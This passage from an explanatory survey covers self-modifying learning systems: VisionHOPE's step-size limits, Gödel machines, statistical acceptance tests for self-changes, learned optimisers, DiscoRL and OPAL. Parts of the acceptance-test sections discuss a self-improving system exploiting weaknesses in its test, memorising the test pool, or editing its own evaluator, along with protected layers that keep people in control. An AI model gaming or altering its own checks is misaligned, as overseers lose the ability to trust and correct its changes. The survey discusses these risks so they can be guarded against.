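Peng and colleagues write the retention as α. The first three memories are square matrices, and the other two are single rows. A fixed matrix produces the query, so this part of the model does not adapt within an image.

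For each patch, the model first generates k, v, η and ρ from the current memories. Next, every memory M computes its response to the key, Mk, and a target of its own, Mv. The error is Mk − Mv, or Mδ, where δ = k − v. The model then updates all five memories with the same formula:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M(\rho I - \eta k k^\top) - \eta M\delta k^\top$$

The first term keeps a share ρ of the old memory and reduces its response to the current key. The second corrects the error. M is a factor of both terms, so the whole update is a multiplication, M_new = MT, by the transition matrix

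$$T = \rho I - \eta\,(k+\delta)\,k^\top$$

The key, value, learning-rate and retention memories produce the ingredients of T, and T then changes all of these memories, so they respond differently to the next patch. In practice, the model generates the ingredients for a whole row or column of patches at once, using the memories as they stood at the start of that row or column. This makes it 2.86 times as fast as a version that updates the memories after every patch.

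### How the update can amplify itself

Whether the memories can grow depends on the norm of T, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Applying T to a vector of length one in the direction of k gives a vector of length at least

$$\eta\,\lVert k\rVert\,\lVert k+\delta\rVert - \rho$$

If this exceeds 1, T can enlarge a memory. Suppose k = (1, 0), δ = (2, 0), the retention is 0.9 and the step size is 1. Then k + δ = (3, 0), and

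$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 - 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norm is 2.1. Any part of a memory that responds to the first coordinate more than doubles and changes sign.

The next transition can be even larger, because the value memory has grown too. VisionHOPE rescales each key to a length of at most one but does not rescale values. Suppose the next patches are identical, with x = (1, 0), and η and ρ stay the same. The value was (−1, 0) before the update and is (2.1, 0) after it. The key becomes (−2.1, 0), which the model rescales to (−1, 0). δ is now (−3.1, 0), and the norm of T rises to 3.2, then to 7.8 on the third patch. After three updates, the affected part of each memory is more than 50 times its original size.

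A step size of 1 is extreme, since VisionHOPE's initial setting is about 0.017. Smaller steps can also amplify if the value points in the same direction as the key and is much longer. With v = 10k, a key of length one and the initial settings, T stretches that direction by a factor of 1.039. If the factor stayed the same for all 196 patches of a 14 by 14 grid, the total growth would be about 1,700-fold.

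### Two limits on the step size

Peng and colleagues prevent this growth by reducing η before the model uses it. Their *soft cap* limits the part of the update that depends on δ. Leaving out a tiny constant that avoids division by zero, it is

$$\eta_{\text{cap}} = \frac{1-\rho}{\lVert\delta\rVert}, \qquad \bar\eta = \eta_{\text{cap}}\left(1 - e^{-\eta/\eta_{\text{cap}}}\right)$$

The reduced step η̄ is close to η when η is small compared with η_cap, and levels off just below η_cap when η is large. The cap falls as ρ rises because a memory that retains more of its old content has less room for new feedback.

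A *spectral clamp* then limits the part that depends only on the key:

$$\tilde\eta = \min\left(\bar\eta,\ \frac{2\rho}{\lVert k\rVert^2}\right)$$

In the worked case, η_cap is 0.1/2, or 0.05. The raw step of 1 is 20 times larger, so the soft cap reduces it to almost exactly 0.05. The clamp's limit is 1.8 and has no effect. The controlled transition is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 - 0.05\times 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

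and its norm is 0.9.

The proof that this always works splits T into two parts:

$$A = \rho I - \tilde\eta kk^\top, \qquad B = -\tilde\eta\,\delta k^\top$$

A multiplies the direction of k by ρ − η̃‖k‖² and every perpendicular direction by ρ. The clamp keeps η̃‖k‖² between 0 and 2ρ, so the first of these factors lies between −ρ and ρ, and the norm of A is at most ρ. The norm of B is η̃‖δ‖‖k‖. Since the key's length is at most one and η̃ is below (1 − ρ)/‖δ‖, this is less than 1 − ρ. Adding the two bounds gives

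$$\lVert T\rVert < \rho + (1-\rho) = 1$$

Therefore, no update can increase the size of any memory, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Peng and colleagues call this non-expansion and extend the proof to the faster version, where the memories are no larger at the end of each row or column than at its start.

The extension also shows that all five memories undergo the same multiplications. The combined effect of these multiplications is a single matrix, G, that multiplies each memory's starting value. In the published models G is 16 by 16, and each layer has many separate sets of five memories, each set with its own G. Within a set, G contains everything the memories have learned from the image so far. The memories can produce different outputs only because outer training gave them different starting values.

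Non-expansion does not guarantee that the model's answers are correct. A memory full of zeros satisfies the theorem but returns zero for every query. If the retention stayed at its initial 0.9, a memory's response to any direction orthogonal to all the keys would also fade, falling to about a billionth of its original strength after 196 patches. Outer training can raise the retention to avoid this, but the theorem does not require it to. The theorem also does not restrict the starting values, which outer training could make too large or wrong.

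VisionHOPE returns to those starting values with every new image, so a bad adaptation lasts for one image at most, but the model also loses anything it learned that might have helped with the next. The building's sensor monitor would have no natural point at which to restart. The theorem holds for any number of steps, so it would still apply over a year of readings. But because the memories can shrink and never grow, the monitor might lose what it had learned about the building, as it would with regular restarts.

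### Testing the parts of VisionHOPE

Peng and colleagues trained variants of a model with 22 million weights on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and measured accuracy on 50,000 validation images.

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 82.3% |
| Without the soft cap | Training diverged |
| With an abrupt limit in place of the soft cap | 81.8% |
| Without the spectral clamp | 82.3% |
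| Learning-rate and retention memories fixed within each image | 82.0% |
| Key and value memories fixed within each image | 81.9% |
| All four of these memories fixed within each image | 81.7% |

Without the soft cap, the numbers inside the network overflowed early in training, so the growth in the worked case is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. The model also trained successfully with an abrupt limit at η_cap, so stability depends on having a limit there, and the smooth curve mainly improves accuracy. The abrupt limit applied to about half of all updates and each time discarded the step size chosen by the learning-rate memory, which Peng and colleagues suggest is why it was less accurate.

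Removing the spectral clamp did not change accuracy, probably because the clamp almost never acts. In the full model, it changed 0.0044% of updates. With a retention of 0.9 and a key of length one, it can act only when the key and value are less than about 0.06 apart. The proof still depends on the clamp, because without it those rare updates have no guaranteed bound.

The benefit of self-modification was small. Fixing the learning-rate and retention memories lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The step size could still vary from patch to patch, but the rule that computed it from the patch could not change. Fixing the key and value memories as well lowered accuracy by 0.6 points in total, or about 300 of the 50,000 images. The content memory continued to adapt in every variant. Peng and colleagues report one accuracy for each variant and no spread across repeated training runs, so differences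 of a few tenths of a point are uncertain.

The full model beat comparable designs with fixed update rules, including Vision-TTT, which scored 81.8% with 26 million weights. Some of that lead may come from other features, such as VisionHOPE's reading of the patches in four directions. A version that read them in only one direction scored 81.6%, slightly below the version with all four memories fixed.

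## What an acceptance test can guarantee about a self-modification

VisionHOPE's step-size limits do not check whether an update improves the answers. A system that makes larger and longer-lasting changes to itself can check each one before or after adopting it. The evidence for what such checks can guarantee comes from proofs, simulations and benchmark tests, not from deployed systems.

### Prove first, or undo later

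In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that adds up future rewards and subtracts a penalty for computation. The searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite now gives more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the program makes the rewrite.

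A Gödel machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching for other rewrites, so the proof must show that making this rewrite now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. The same rule applies to rewrites of the proof searcher, which makes the machine fully self-referential.

Nobody can supply such proofs for a typical learning system. To change the sensor monitor's step size, a Gödel machine would need axioms about how often the heating changes and how often technicians make mistakes, and a proof about the monitor's future performance under those axioms. Axioms can express uncertainty as probabilities, as Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, but the model and the proof are hard to obtain. Some useful rewrites also have no proof, because any consistent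 formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore those rewrites, along with any whose proofs would take too much time or memory.

In 1997, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering published the success-story algorithm, which needs no proofs. The system changes itself freely, including how it makes changes, and saves what it overwrites. At intervals, it calculates the average reward per unit of time since each surviving change. This rate must be higher for each change than for the one before it. If the latest change fails this check, the system undoes it and checks again.

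Suppose the monitor earns a point for each correct call-out and has earned 200 points in 100 days, or 2.0 a day. It made change A on day 40 and has since earned 150 points, or 2.5 a day. It made change B on day 80 and has since earned 40 points, or 2.0 a day. The algorithm undoes B and keeps A, although A could still fail a later check. But if faults became easier to spot after day 40 only because the heating went off, the algorithm would keep A even though A had not helped.

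### The trouble with testing many candidates

A statistical test gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, but it accounts for chance in the results. The system runs the current version and the candidate on the same sample of tasks, and adopts the candidate only if its lead would be unlikely to arise by chance. A test at the 5% level accepts a candidate that is no better than the current version at most 5% of the time.

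That is reasonable for one candidate, but a system that keeps proposing changes will run many tests. Suppose it tries 50 worthless candidates, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Many agents use a much weaker rule, called greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate whose score went up. A worthless candidate can pass this test nearly half the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the rule on small language models that solved school-level problems while another model suggested edits to their instructions, and scored every edit on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 spurious edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of the edits it kept brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 problems, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

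### An error budget for the system's lifetime

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025 and have since revised, limits the chance of a mistake across all the tests a system ever runs. The operator chooses that chance, δ. Before test k, the system freezes the incumbent and the candidate and sets aside an error allowance, α_k. If the candidate is no improvement, the test must satisfy

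$$P(\text{test } k \text{ accepts} \mid \text{everything known before it}) \le \alpha_k$$

The allowances must also add up to no more than δ. By the theorem, the chance of ever accepting a candidate that isn't an improvement is then at most δ, however many tests the system runs.

The proof takes two steps. Let F_k be the event that test k accepts a candidate that is no improvement. By the condition above, the probability of F_k is at most the expected value of α_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

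$$P(F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots) \le \sum_k P(F_k) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k\Big] \le \delta$$

This holds even if the events are not independent. The system can therefore use earlier results to choose its next candidate, provided the data in the next test are not biased for or against that candidate. If the system changes only through accepted candidates and the measure of performance stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true score never falls.

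One suitable allocation is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

The terms sum to δ after cancellation, so the operator doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance. Failed tests also use up their allowances, and a restart must not reset k to 1.

The amount of evidence that a small allowance demands depends on the test. Suppose each comparison gives a difference between −1 and 1, as when both versions receive a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, then allows acceptance when the observed average gain exceeds

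$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of comparisons, fixed in advance. For an observed gain of 0.05, this means n must be at least 800 ln(1/α_k). With δ = 0.05, the requirements are:

| Test | Error allowance | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 2,950 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 3,830 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 6,160 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 9,770 |

The allowance shrinks about 5,000-fold between the first test and the hundredth, but the data requirement only slightly more than triples. The size of the gain matters more, since halving it quadruples the requirement. A candidate whose true gain is 0.05 will sometimes show a smaller gain in the sample. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, about 9,460 comparisons for test 1 and 14,730 for test 10 are enough to guarantee at least a 90% chance of accepting it. Fewer may suffice, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of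 the differences and other tests can use more of the data.

### Testing a learning strategy costs more

Each comparison has to match what the system is about to adopt. If the candidate is a fixed threshold for the sensor monitor, one inspected sensor can supply a comparison. A technician who inspects ten sensors a day would need about ten months to complete the first test in the table.

A new step size takes much longer to judge. If each comparison lasted one season in one building, the first test would need 2,950 such seasons. Simulations could supply them, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulated buildings.

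Wu and colleagues also distinguish a trained model from a training procedure. In their most realistic experiment, they trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, then trained three copies further with different step sizes. The best copy used a tenth of the original step size. In 25,000 comparisons, only this copy was right 3,941 times and only the incumbent 954 times, so the test accepted the copy. Its accuracy on a separate set of images was 77.4%, up from 65.4%.

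The next candidate, trained from the accepted model, had gained 0.43 points on the data used to select it. In its own 25,000 comparisons, the candidate was right and the incumbent wrong 401 times, while the reverse happened 405 times, and the test rejected it. Its advantage was later estimated at only 0.04 points on the separate images. The certificate for the accepted model covers only that set of weights, so it does not establish that cutting the step size would help in another training run. Two tests are also too few to show how often the method makes mistakes.

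In one simulation, the system adjusted the number of intervals used to approximate integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. At the looser of two accuracy settings, adopting any candidate that looked better in eight comparisons led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine produced no false acceptances and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also produced no false acceptances and used slightly fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine. At the stricter setting, even the eight-comparison rule produced no false acceptances, so the extra testing had no benefit.

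In a set of more artificial simulations, the lifetime budget did reduce false acceptances, which occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate 5% tests. But nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect, and its final performance was lower because it rejected more of the useful changes.

### Watching the evidence arrive

The Hoeffding test above is valid only if the operator fixes n beforehand and checks the result once. Checking after every comparison and stopping at the first good result makes a candidate more likely to pass by chance. A test based on *e-values* avoids this problem. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is no improvement.

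PACE is usually explained as a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money and stakes half of what it has on the candidate for each problem that exactly one of the two versions gets right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are no more likely than losses, so the expected amount of money never rises.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20 units. Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins. The operator can watch every result, and stop early when the evidence is strong, without weakening the guarantee.

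The size of the stake affects which improvements the test accepts. With a stake of one half, the money tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 55% is better than the incumbent, but the money will usually run out. Smaller stakes suit small improvements, and Wu and colleagues split the starting money across four stakes, from 0.1 to 0.75.

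To test whether PACE would keep real improvements, ZayxShawn gave agents a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help. PACE made one change per run, always the right one, but this was only five acceptances per model. For the larger model, the average gain was 0.74 with PACE and 0.54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. With a less harmful instruction, greedy acceptance gained slightly more, 0.18 against 0.14. When the improvement was obvious, a paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE.

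PACE guarantees that each worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false acceptances across the whole run. Fifty worthless candidates could produce 2.5 false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn tried correcting for the number of tests but found that the corrected version sometimes missed the real improvement.

### When the system influences its own test

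The theorem requires data that are fair to the candidate, and a self-modifying system can violate that requirement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) identifies two ways this can happen. The process that proposes changes may learn to exploit weaknesses in the test. An accepted change may also alter the data the system later receives. For instance, if the monitor adopts a higher threshold, technicians inspect different sensors.

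Sengupta's test for changes to an agent's *harness*, the instructions, tools and code around its language model, makes an allowance for that shift. Incumbent and candidate attempt the same tasks, and the test calculates a lower confidence limit, L, for the candidate's gain. It also calculates W₁, the average distance by which the incumbent's rewards would have to move to match the candidate's. The system accepts the candidate if

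$$L - sW_1 \ge -\tau$$

where s is an estimate of how strongly changes to the system affect its data, and τ is a small tolerated loss.

This correction can be severe. W₁ is always at least as large as the measured gain, because a real improvement also moves the rewards. If s is 0.5, the correction removes at least half the measured gain. If s is 1 or more, the left side can never be positive, so even an excellent candidate can pass only by using the tolerance. The operator therefore needs a good estimate of s, which may be hard to get before the system has made many changes.

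The individual statistical tools have proofs, but Sengupta does not claim to have proved the combination safe. It remains open whether the lifetime guarantee holds when proposals exploit the test and changes shift the data. He notes that a theorem's conclusion can still be true when its assumptions are broken, so the system may behave well even without a certificate.

The experiments do not settle this, because Sengupta left this test out of the live runs to save time. In single runs on 52 software-repair tasks, the rest of his architecture raised the number of tasks solved from 24 to 28 for one model and from 29 to 34 for another.

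### Accepting small losses

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, take a more permissive approach. Their method, TRUST, asks for evidence that the candidate is not unacceptably worse than the incumbent. If Δ is the true change in score and ε is the tolerated loss, TRUST accepts when the evidence is strong enough to reject

$$\Delta \le -\varepsilon$$

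It also allows some unacceptable changes, as long as they make up a limited share of the changes it accepts. The *false evolution rate* is

$$\text{FER}_\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{accepted changes with } \Delta \le -\varepsilon}{\max(1,\ \text{all accepted changes})}\right]$$

If a run accepts ten changes and three of them lose ε or more, its fraction of false acceptances is 0.3. TRUST keeps the average of this fraction over possible runs below a limit q. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead limits the chance of even one false acceptance.

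Each acceptance enlarges the denominator, so TRUST can relax later tests. In the experiments, q was 0.30 and there were 30 rounds, so by default each round's error allowance is 0.01 times one more than the number of changes accepted so far. After four acceptances, the allowance is 0.05 and the evidence has to reach 20. Under the allocation above for the Statistical Gödel Machine, the allowance at test 30 would be 0.00005 and the evidence would have to reach 18,600. A language model can increase the allowance for promising candidates, but only before the test begins. Poor judgements by the model may waste the budget, but they don't break the guarantee.

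TRUST also corrects for reused test data, because a system that has seen its results on some examples may propose changes that suit those examples in particular. The correction, β, requires stronger evidence from examples used in earlier rounds. With ε = 0.10 and β = 0.01, the tolerated loss on fully reused data falls from 10 points to 8. The proof assumes that reuse makes an unacceptable candidate look better by no more than the correction allows for, and Gao and colleagues offer no way to determine the right β from data.

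They compared TRUST with other rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models and five runs for each combination. The agents could change their reasoning instructions, memory and workflow. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

| Rule | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that did not improve the score | Improving candidates accepted |
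|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

TRUST rejected about six out of seven improving candidates and still finished slightly ahead of greedy acceptance, by 1.2 points on average. Greedy acceptance lost some of its early gains, though it did better in two of the six combinations. The two methods differed more in reliability, with the biggest drop in score during a run averaging 0.05 points for TRUST and 5.0 for greedy acceptance.

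The Statistical Gödel Machine had 200 validation examples for each benchmark, too few to accept many changes. With the allocation above, a Hoeffding test on all 200 would need an observed gain of 19 points to accept a change at the first test and 28 points at the tenth. The machine accepted three changes in total across the 30 runs.

TRUST's tolerance can let small losses accumulate over long runs. Five accepted changes that each lost 9 points would add up to a 45-point loss, yet none would count towards the false evolution rate when ε is 0.10. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this gradual decline in 2021, in rules for approving updates to medical software, and called it *bio-creep*. Gao and colleagues' lower bound on the final gain includes a deduction for such losses. Comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version, as well as with the incumbent, would help detect this decline.

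### What the chosen score leaves out

All these guarantees concern an average score that people chose. A candidate can raise the average while doing worse on a rare but important task. Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions might well have passed a test based on its reward, because that reward had encouraged it.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) gives an idea of how common such trade-offs can be. In its experiments, an agent proposed lasting rules in response to its failures, and a separate program replayed earlier cases to decide whether to keep each rule. Of 383 proposals it rejected based on these replays, 211 had fixed the original failure but made some protected behaviour worse. A test of only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Each round checked at most two protected cases, so the program may have missed other conflicts.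 Performance also declined as individually approved rules accumulated, which is a reason to retest the whole set periodically.

The guarantee also applies only to the data the test samples from. Wu and colleagues drew their ImageNet comparisons at random from a fixed pool of 49,968 images. Fresh random draws keep the test valid even when an image is repeated, but only for accuracy on that pool. A candidate that memorised the pool would pass, and the theorem would still hold, but the candidate might do no better on new images. Similarly, a test on summer readings does not guarantee the monitor's performance in October, which is one reason to release even an accepted change in stages.

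Changing the test voids the guarantee. The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore keeps the scoring rule, the test data and the record of allowances used in a protected layer that candidates cannot alter. Schmidhuber's original machine could rewrite its own proof searcher if it proved that this would help. The statistical version does not allow such changes, so people still control the top level.

Sometimes the test needs to change because it has stopped measuring what people care about. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that can edit its local evaluator, but only when that evaluator disagrees with a real-world one. According to the paper's limitations section, such edits need different rules from edits that only guide the agent. The system must then have no control over the real-world evaluator.

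### Limits on continued improvement

A higher score may show only that the system finds answers faster. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates this with small logic programs built from seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. A search that learned from its failed attempts needed an average of 10.4 checks to find a correct program, compared with 1,094 for one that did not. Yet both could eventually produce the same 2,187 programs. When the rules allowed changes to only four gates, every search method was limited to the same 81 programs. The system could solve new tasks only after someone widened its permissions.

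Repeating a check does not widen what it can accept, either. Lu proves that if a single check is wrong at most a third of the time, a majority vote of N independent checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 83 checks bring the error below 1%. But if a language-model judge consistently approves a certain kind of wrong answer, asking it 83 times only makes the approval more certain. The judge's mistakes also tend to be correlated, whereas the theorem requires them to be independent.

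The need for evidence can eventually stop a system from improving. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, conclude that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement can go. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for tests that share a shrinking lifetime budget. If the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of acceptances over the system's life is finite.

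The betting test shows why. Suppose each test includes at most 40 problems on which the two versions disagree, and half the money is staked on each. A candidate that won all 40 would finish with about 11 million units. Under the allocation above, the amount required for acceptance exceeds that from test 744 onward, so the system would reject even a perfect candidate. An operator can avoid this by collecting more evidence for later tests. Resetting the budget would also make acceptance possible again, but the original lifetime guarantee would no longer hold without a new argument.

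## Experiments with learned update rules

An acceptance test that needs thousands of comparisons suits occasional changes, but an update rule changes the task parameters at every step, and a neural network may take tens of thousands of steps in one training run. Researchers have tried replacing the usual hand-written rule with a learned one in benchmark tests and simulations, but not in deployed systems. Learned rules can be faster than hand-written ones, but they often fail in conditions their own training did not cover. Some researchers have therefore designed guards that switch back to a hand-written rule.

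### Neural networks as optimisers

Adam and AdamW, two widely used hand-written optimisers, compute each weight's change from running averages of its past gradients and squared gradients. A *learned optimiser* computes the change with a small neural network. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, build on a common design in which the network receives a few numbers about one weight, such as its current gradient and its average recent gradient. The network returns a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight changes by the rule

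$$w \leftarrow w - c_1\, d\, e^{c_2 m}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, usually 0.001. The learning strategy φ now consists of the small network's own weights. In *meta-training*, the outer loop uses the network to train many other models and adjusts φ to reduce the total loss along the way.

Andrychowicz and colleagues popularised this approach in 2016 with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. Learned rules were not always better than hand-written ones. Antoniou notes in *How to train your MAML* that MAML, which uses ordinary gradient steps, could outperform a method that used an LSTM to produce the steps. In 2022, Metz and colleagues tried to make learned optimisers more versatile by meta-training one, VeLO, on a much larger scale across many tasks.

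Long training runs and unfamiliar models have been recurring problems for learned optimisers. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) meta-trained an optimiser of the 2016 kind to train a very small network to recognise handwritten digits. On the same digits and the same kind of network, it trained faster than the hand-written optimisers for about 1,000 steps, and then the loss began to rise. When they used it on a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the loss rose almost from the start.

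### Training an optimiser for longer runs

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on long runs partly to accumulated error, because a mistake at one step affects the weights at every later step. Meta-training also usually starts each practice run from random weights, so the optimiser is trained far more on the early steps than on the late ones, where it is more likely to fail.

The ELO method saves the state of each practice run at its lowest loss and often starts the next run from there. This gives the learned optimiser more practice with late steps, but on its own it made meta-training unstable. ELO therefore begins by having the learned optimiser imitate a hand-written one. At each step, the weights move to a weighted average of where the two optimisers would put them, and the learned optimiser's share rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training.

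The learned optimiser ELO-Celo2 was meta-trained on four collections of 8-by-8-pixel images, using networks with a single hidden layer of 32 units. This took less than seven hours on one H100 chip. The optimiser was then tested on far larger models. On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, it reached a lower validation loss than tuned versions of AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-written optimiser. With 1.3 billion weights, Muon did best. ELO-Celo2 also beat AdamW on two image-recognition models.

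These results are much better than those of the 2016-style optimiser, but ELO-Celo2 still contains a lot of hand-written logic. It uses the same kind of matrix operation as Muon to even out each update's effect in different directions. People also chose its step-size schedule and tuned the step size for each family of optimisers. Huang and colleagues ran the comparisons themselves and acknowledge that hand-written optimisers still dominate in practice. An independent comparison on models with billions of weights would be stronger evidence.

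A learned rule can also be a formula that people can read. In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, Finkelstein and Brum (2026) evolved formulas from the components of standard optimisers. In 25 of 30 small test cases, the search found a formula with a lower error than the best tuned standard optimiser. But each training run lasted only ten passes through the data, and the search selected formulas by their error on the same task, so the winning formulas may do worse on other tasks or over longer runs. The researchers call for larger tests.

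### DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. People normally decide what the agent should predict, typically its future reward, and how it should correct its predictions. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), the outer loop discovered both. It learned the rule only from toy environments, yet agents using the rule achieved what the paper calls "non-trivial performance" on Atari video games.

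DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is a much stronger successor. A DiscoRL agent produces a policy, meaning a probability for each possible action, along with predictions, which are lists of numbers with no meaning specified in advance. The update rule is a separate neural network that takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including the rewards, the ends of episodes, and the agent's policy and predictions at each moment. It outputs a target for the policy and for each prediction, and gradient descent adjusts the agent's weights to bring the agent's outputs closer to these targets.

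The outer loop therefore determines what the extra numbers represent. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page, they capture features of events in the near future, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent's policy will be.

In meta-training, many agents learn in parallel using the current rule, and the outer loop uses meta-gradients to change the rule so that the agents earn more reward. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure, reports that DiscoRL replaced each agent after 20 million to 200 million environment steps. One version, Disco57, reached its best rule after about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in total. *GREMLIN* used 224.8 million, less than a hundredth as many. It also capped the length of each agent's meta-gradient, which prevents one unusual agent from dominating a change to the rule.

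*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives Disco57's Atari score as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. The outer loop had used the same 57 games to discover the rule, so its success on three benchmarks not used for discovery is better evidence of generality: ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels; Crafter, a survival game; and NetHack, a dungeon game. Another version, Disco103, did better still after meta-training on a wider range of environments.

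DiscoRL does not show which way of discovering such rules is best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between methods. DiscoRL's rule can stay fixed once meta-training ends, which benefits an operator because the manufacturer could test the rule before release, as with the sensor monitor's step size.

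### An optimiser that an agent rewrites during training

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPAL, a system that keeps changing the update rule while a model trains. OPAL needs no meta-training. It uses a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as an agent that maintains two programs. One measures properties of the training run that the agent chooses, such as whether successive gradients point in opposite directions. The other is the optimiser. At intervals, the agent reads the measurements and can rewrite either program.

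In one run, the agent alternated between two step sizes every few hundred updates to see which reduced the loss faster. In several others, it switched large weight matrices from AdamW to Muon and left the rest on AdamW. People already use this combination, so OPAL's gains can come from applying known methods at the right time as well as from new ones.

The results below compare OPAL with its starting recipe. A recipe is the full set of choices about the optimiser and its settings. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, and guidance steers image generation towards the requested category.

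| Model | Measure (lower is better) | Starting recipe | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic text, published recipe | Bits per sentence | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Amharic text, best recipe from a search | Bits per sentence | 80.89 | 80.73 |
| LightningDiT images, with guidance | FID | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| RAEv2-B images | FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

When OPAL started from the published recipe on Amharic, it achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement from a search over step sizes, but in a single training run. When it started from the search's best recipe, it improved the score by a further 0.16 bits, which could be due to chance, since Bai and colleagues ran most experiments only once.

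They also trained a small language model on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, and on English text with smaller batches. OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from a public leaderboard. Its advantage was smaller on the leaderboard's own task, where a run lasts only 3,250 updates and many people have already tuned the recipe.

The agent also made mistakes. In one Amharic run, it raised Muon's momentum, which controls how much past updates influence the next one, and reversed the change 323 updates later because the loss had risen. In the LightningDiT run, it added a controller for the step size and removed it 800 updates later. Bai and colleagues describe no separate acceptance test, so a bad edit can affect training until the agent notices and corrects it.

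This delay is clearest in an experiment with four bursts of random images and labels in the training data. OPAL lost 50 and 66 points of test accuracy in the first two, about as much as the fixed optimisers. The agent then wrote a gate that held back any batch with an unusually high loss. OPAL lost 12 points in the third burst and none in the fourth, while comparison optimisers designed to limit spikes still lost between 28 and 76 points in each.

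A similar gate could prevent the sensor monitor from adapting when the heating comes on in October. Genuine readings also produce unusually large errors then, and the gate might hold them back.

OPAL adds little to the cost of training. Running the agent on LightningDiT cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the chips. If training continues while the agent computes each decision, a run takes 1% to 14% longer. If training pauses for each decision, it takes 1.3 to 4.4 times as long.

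### Safe-L2O checks each learned step

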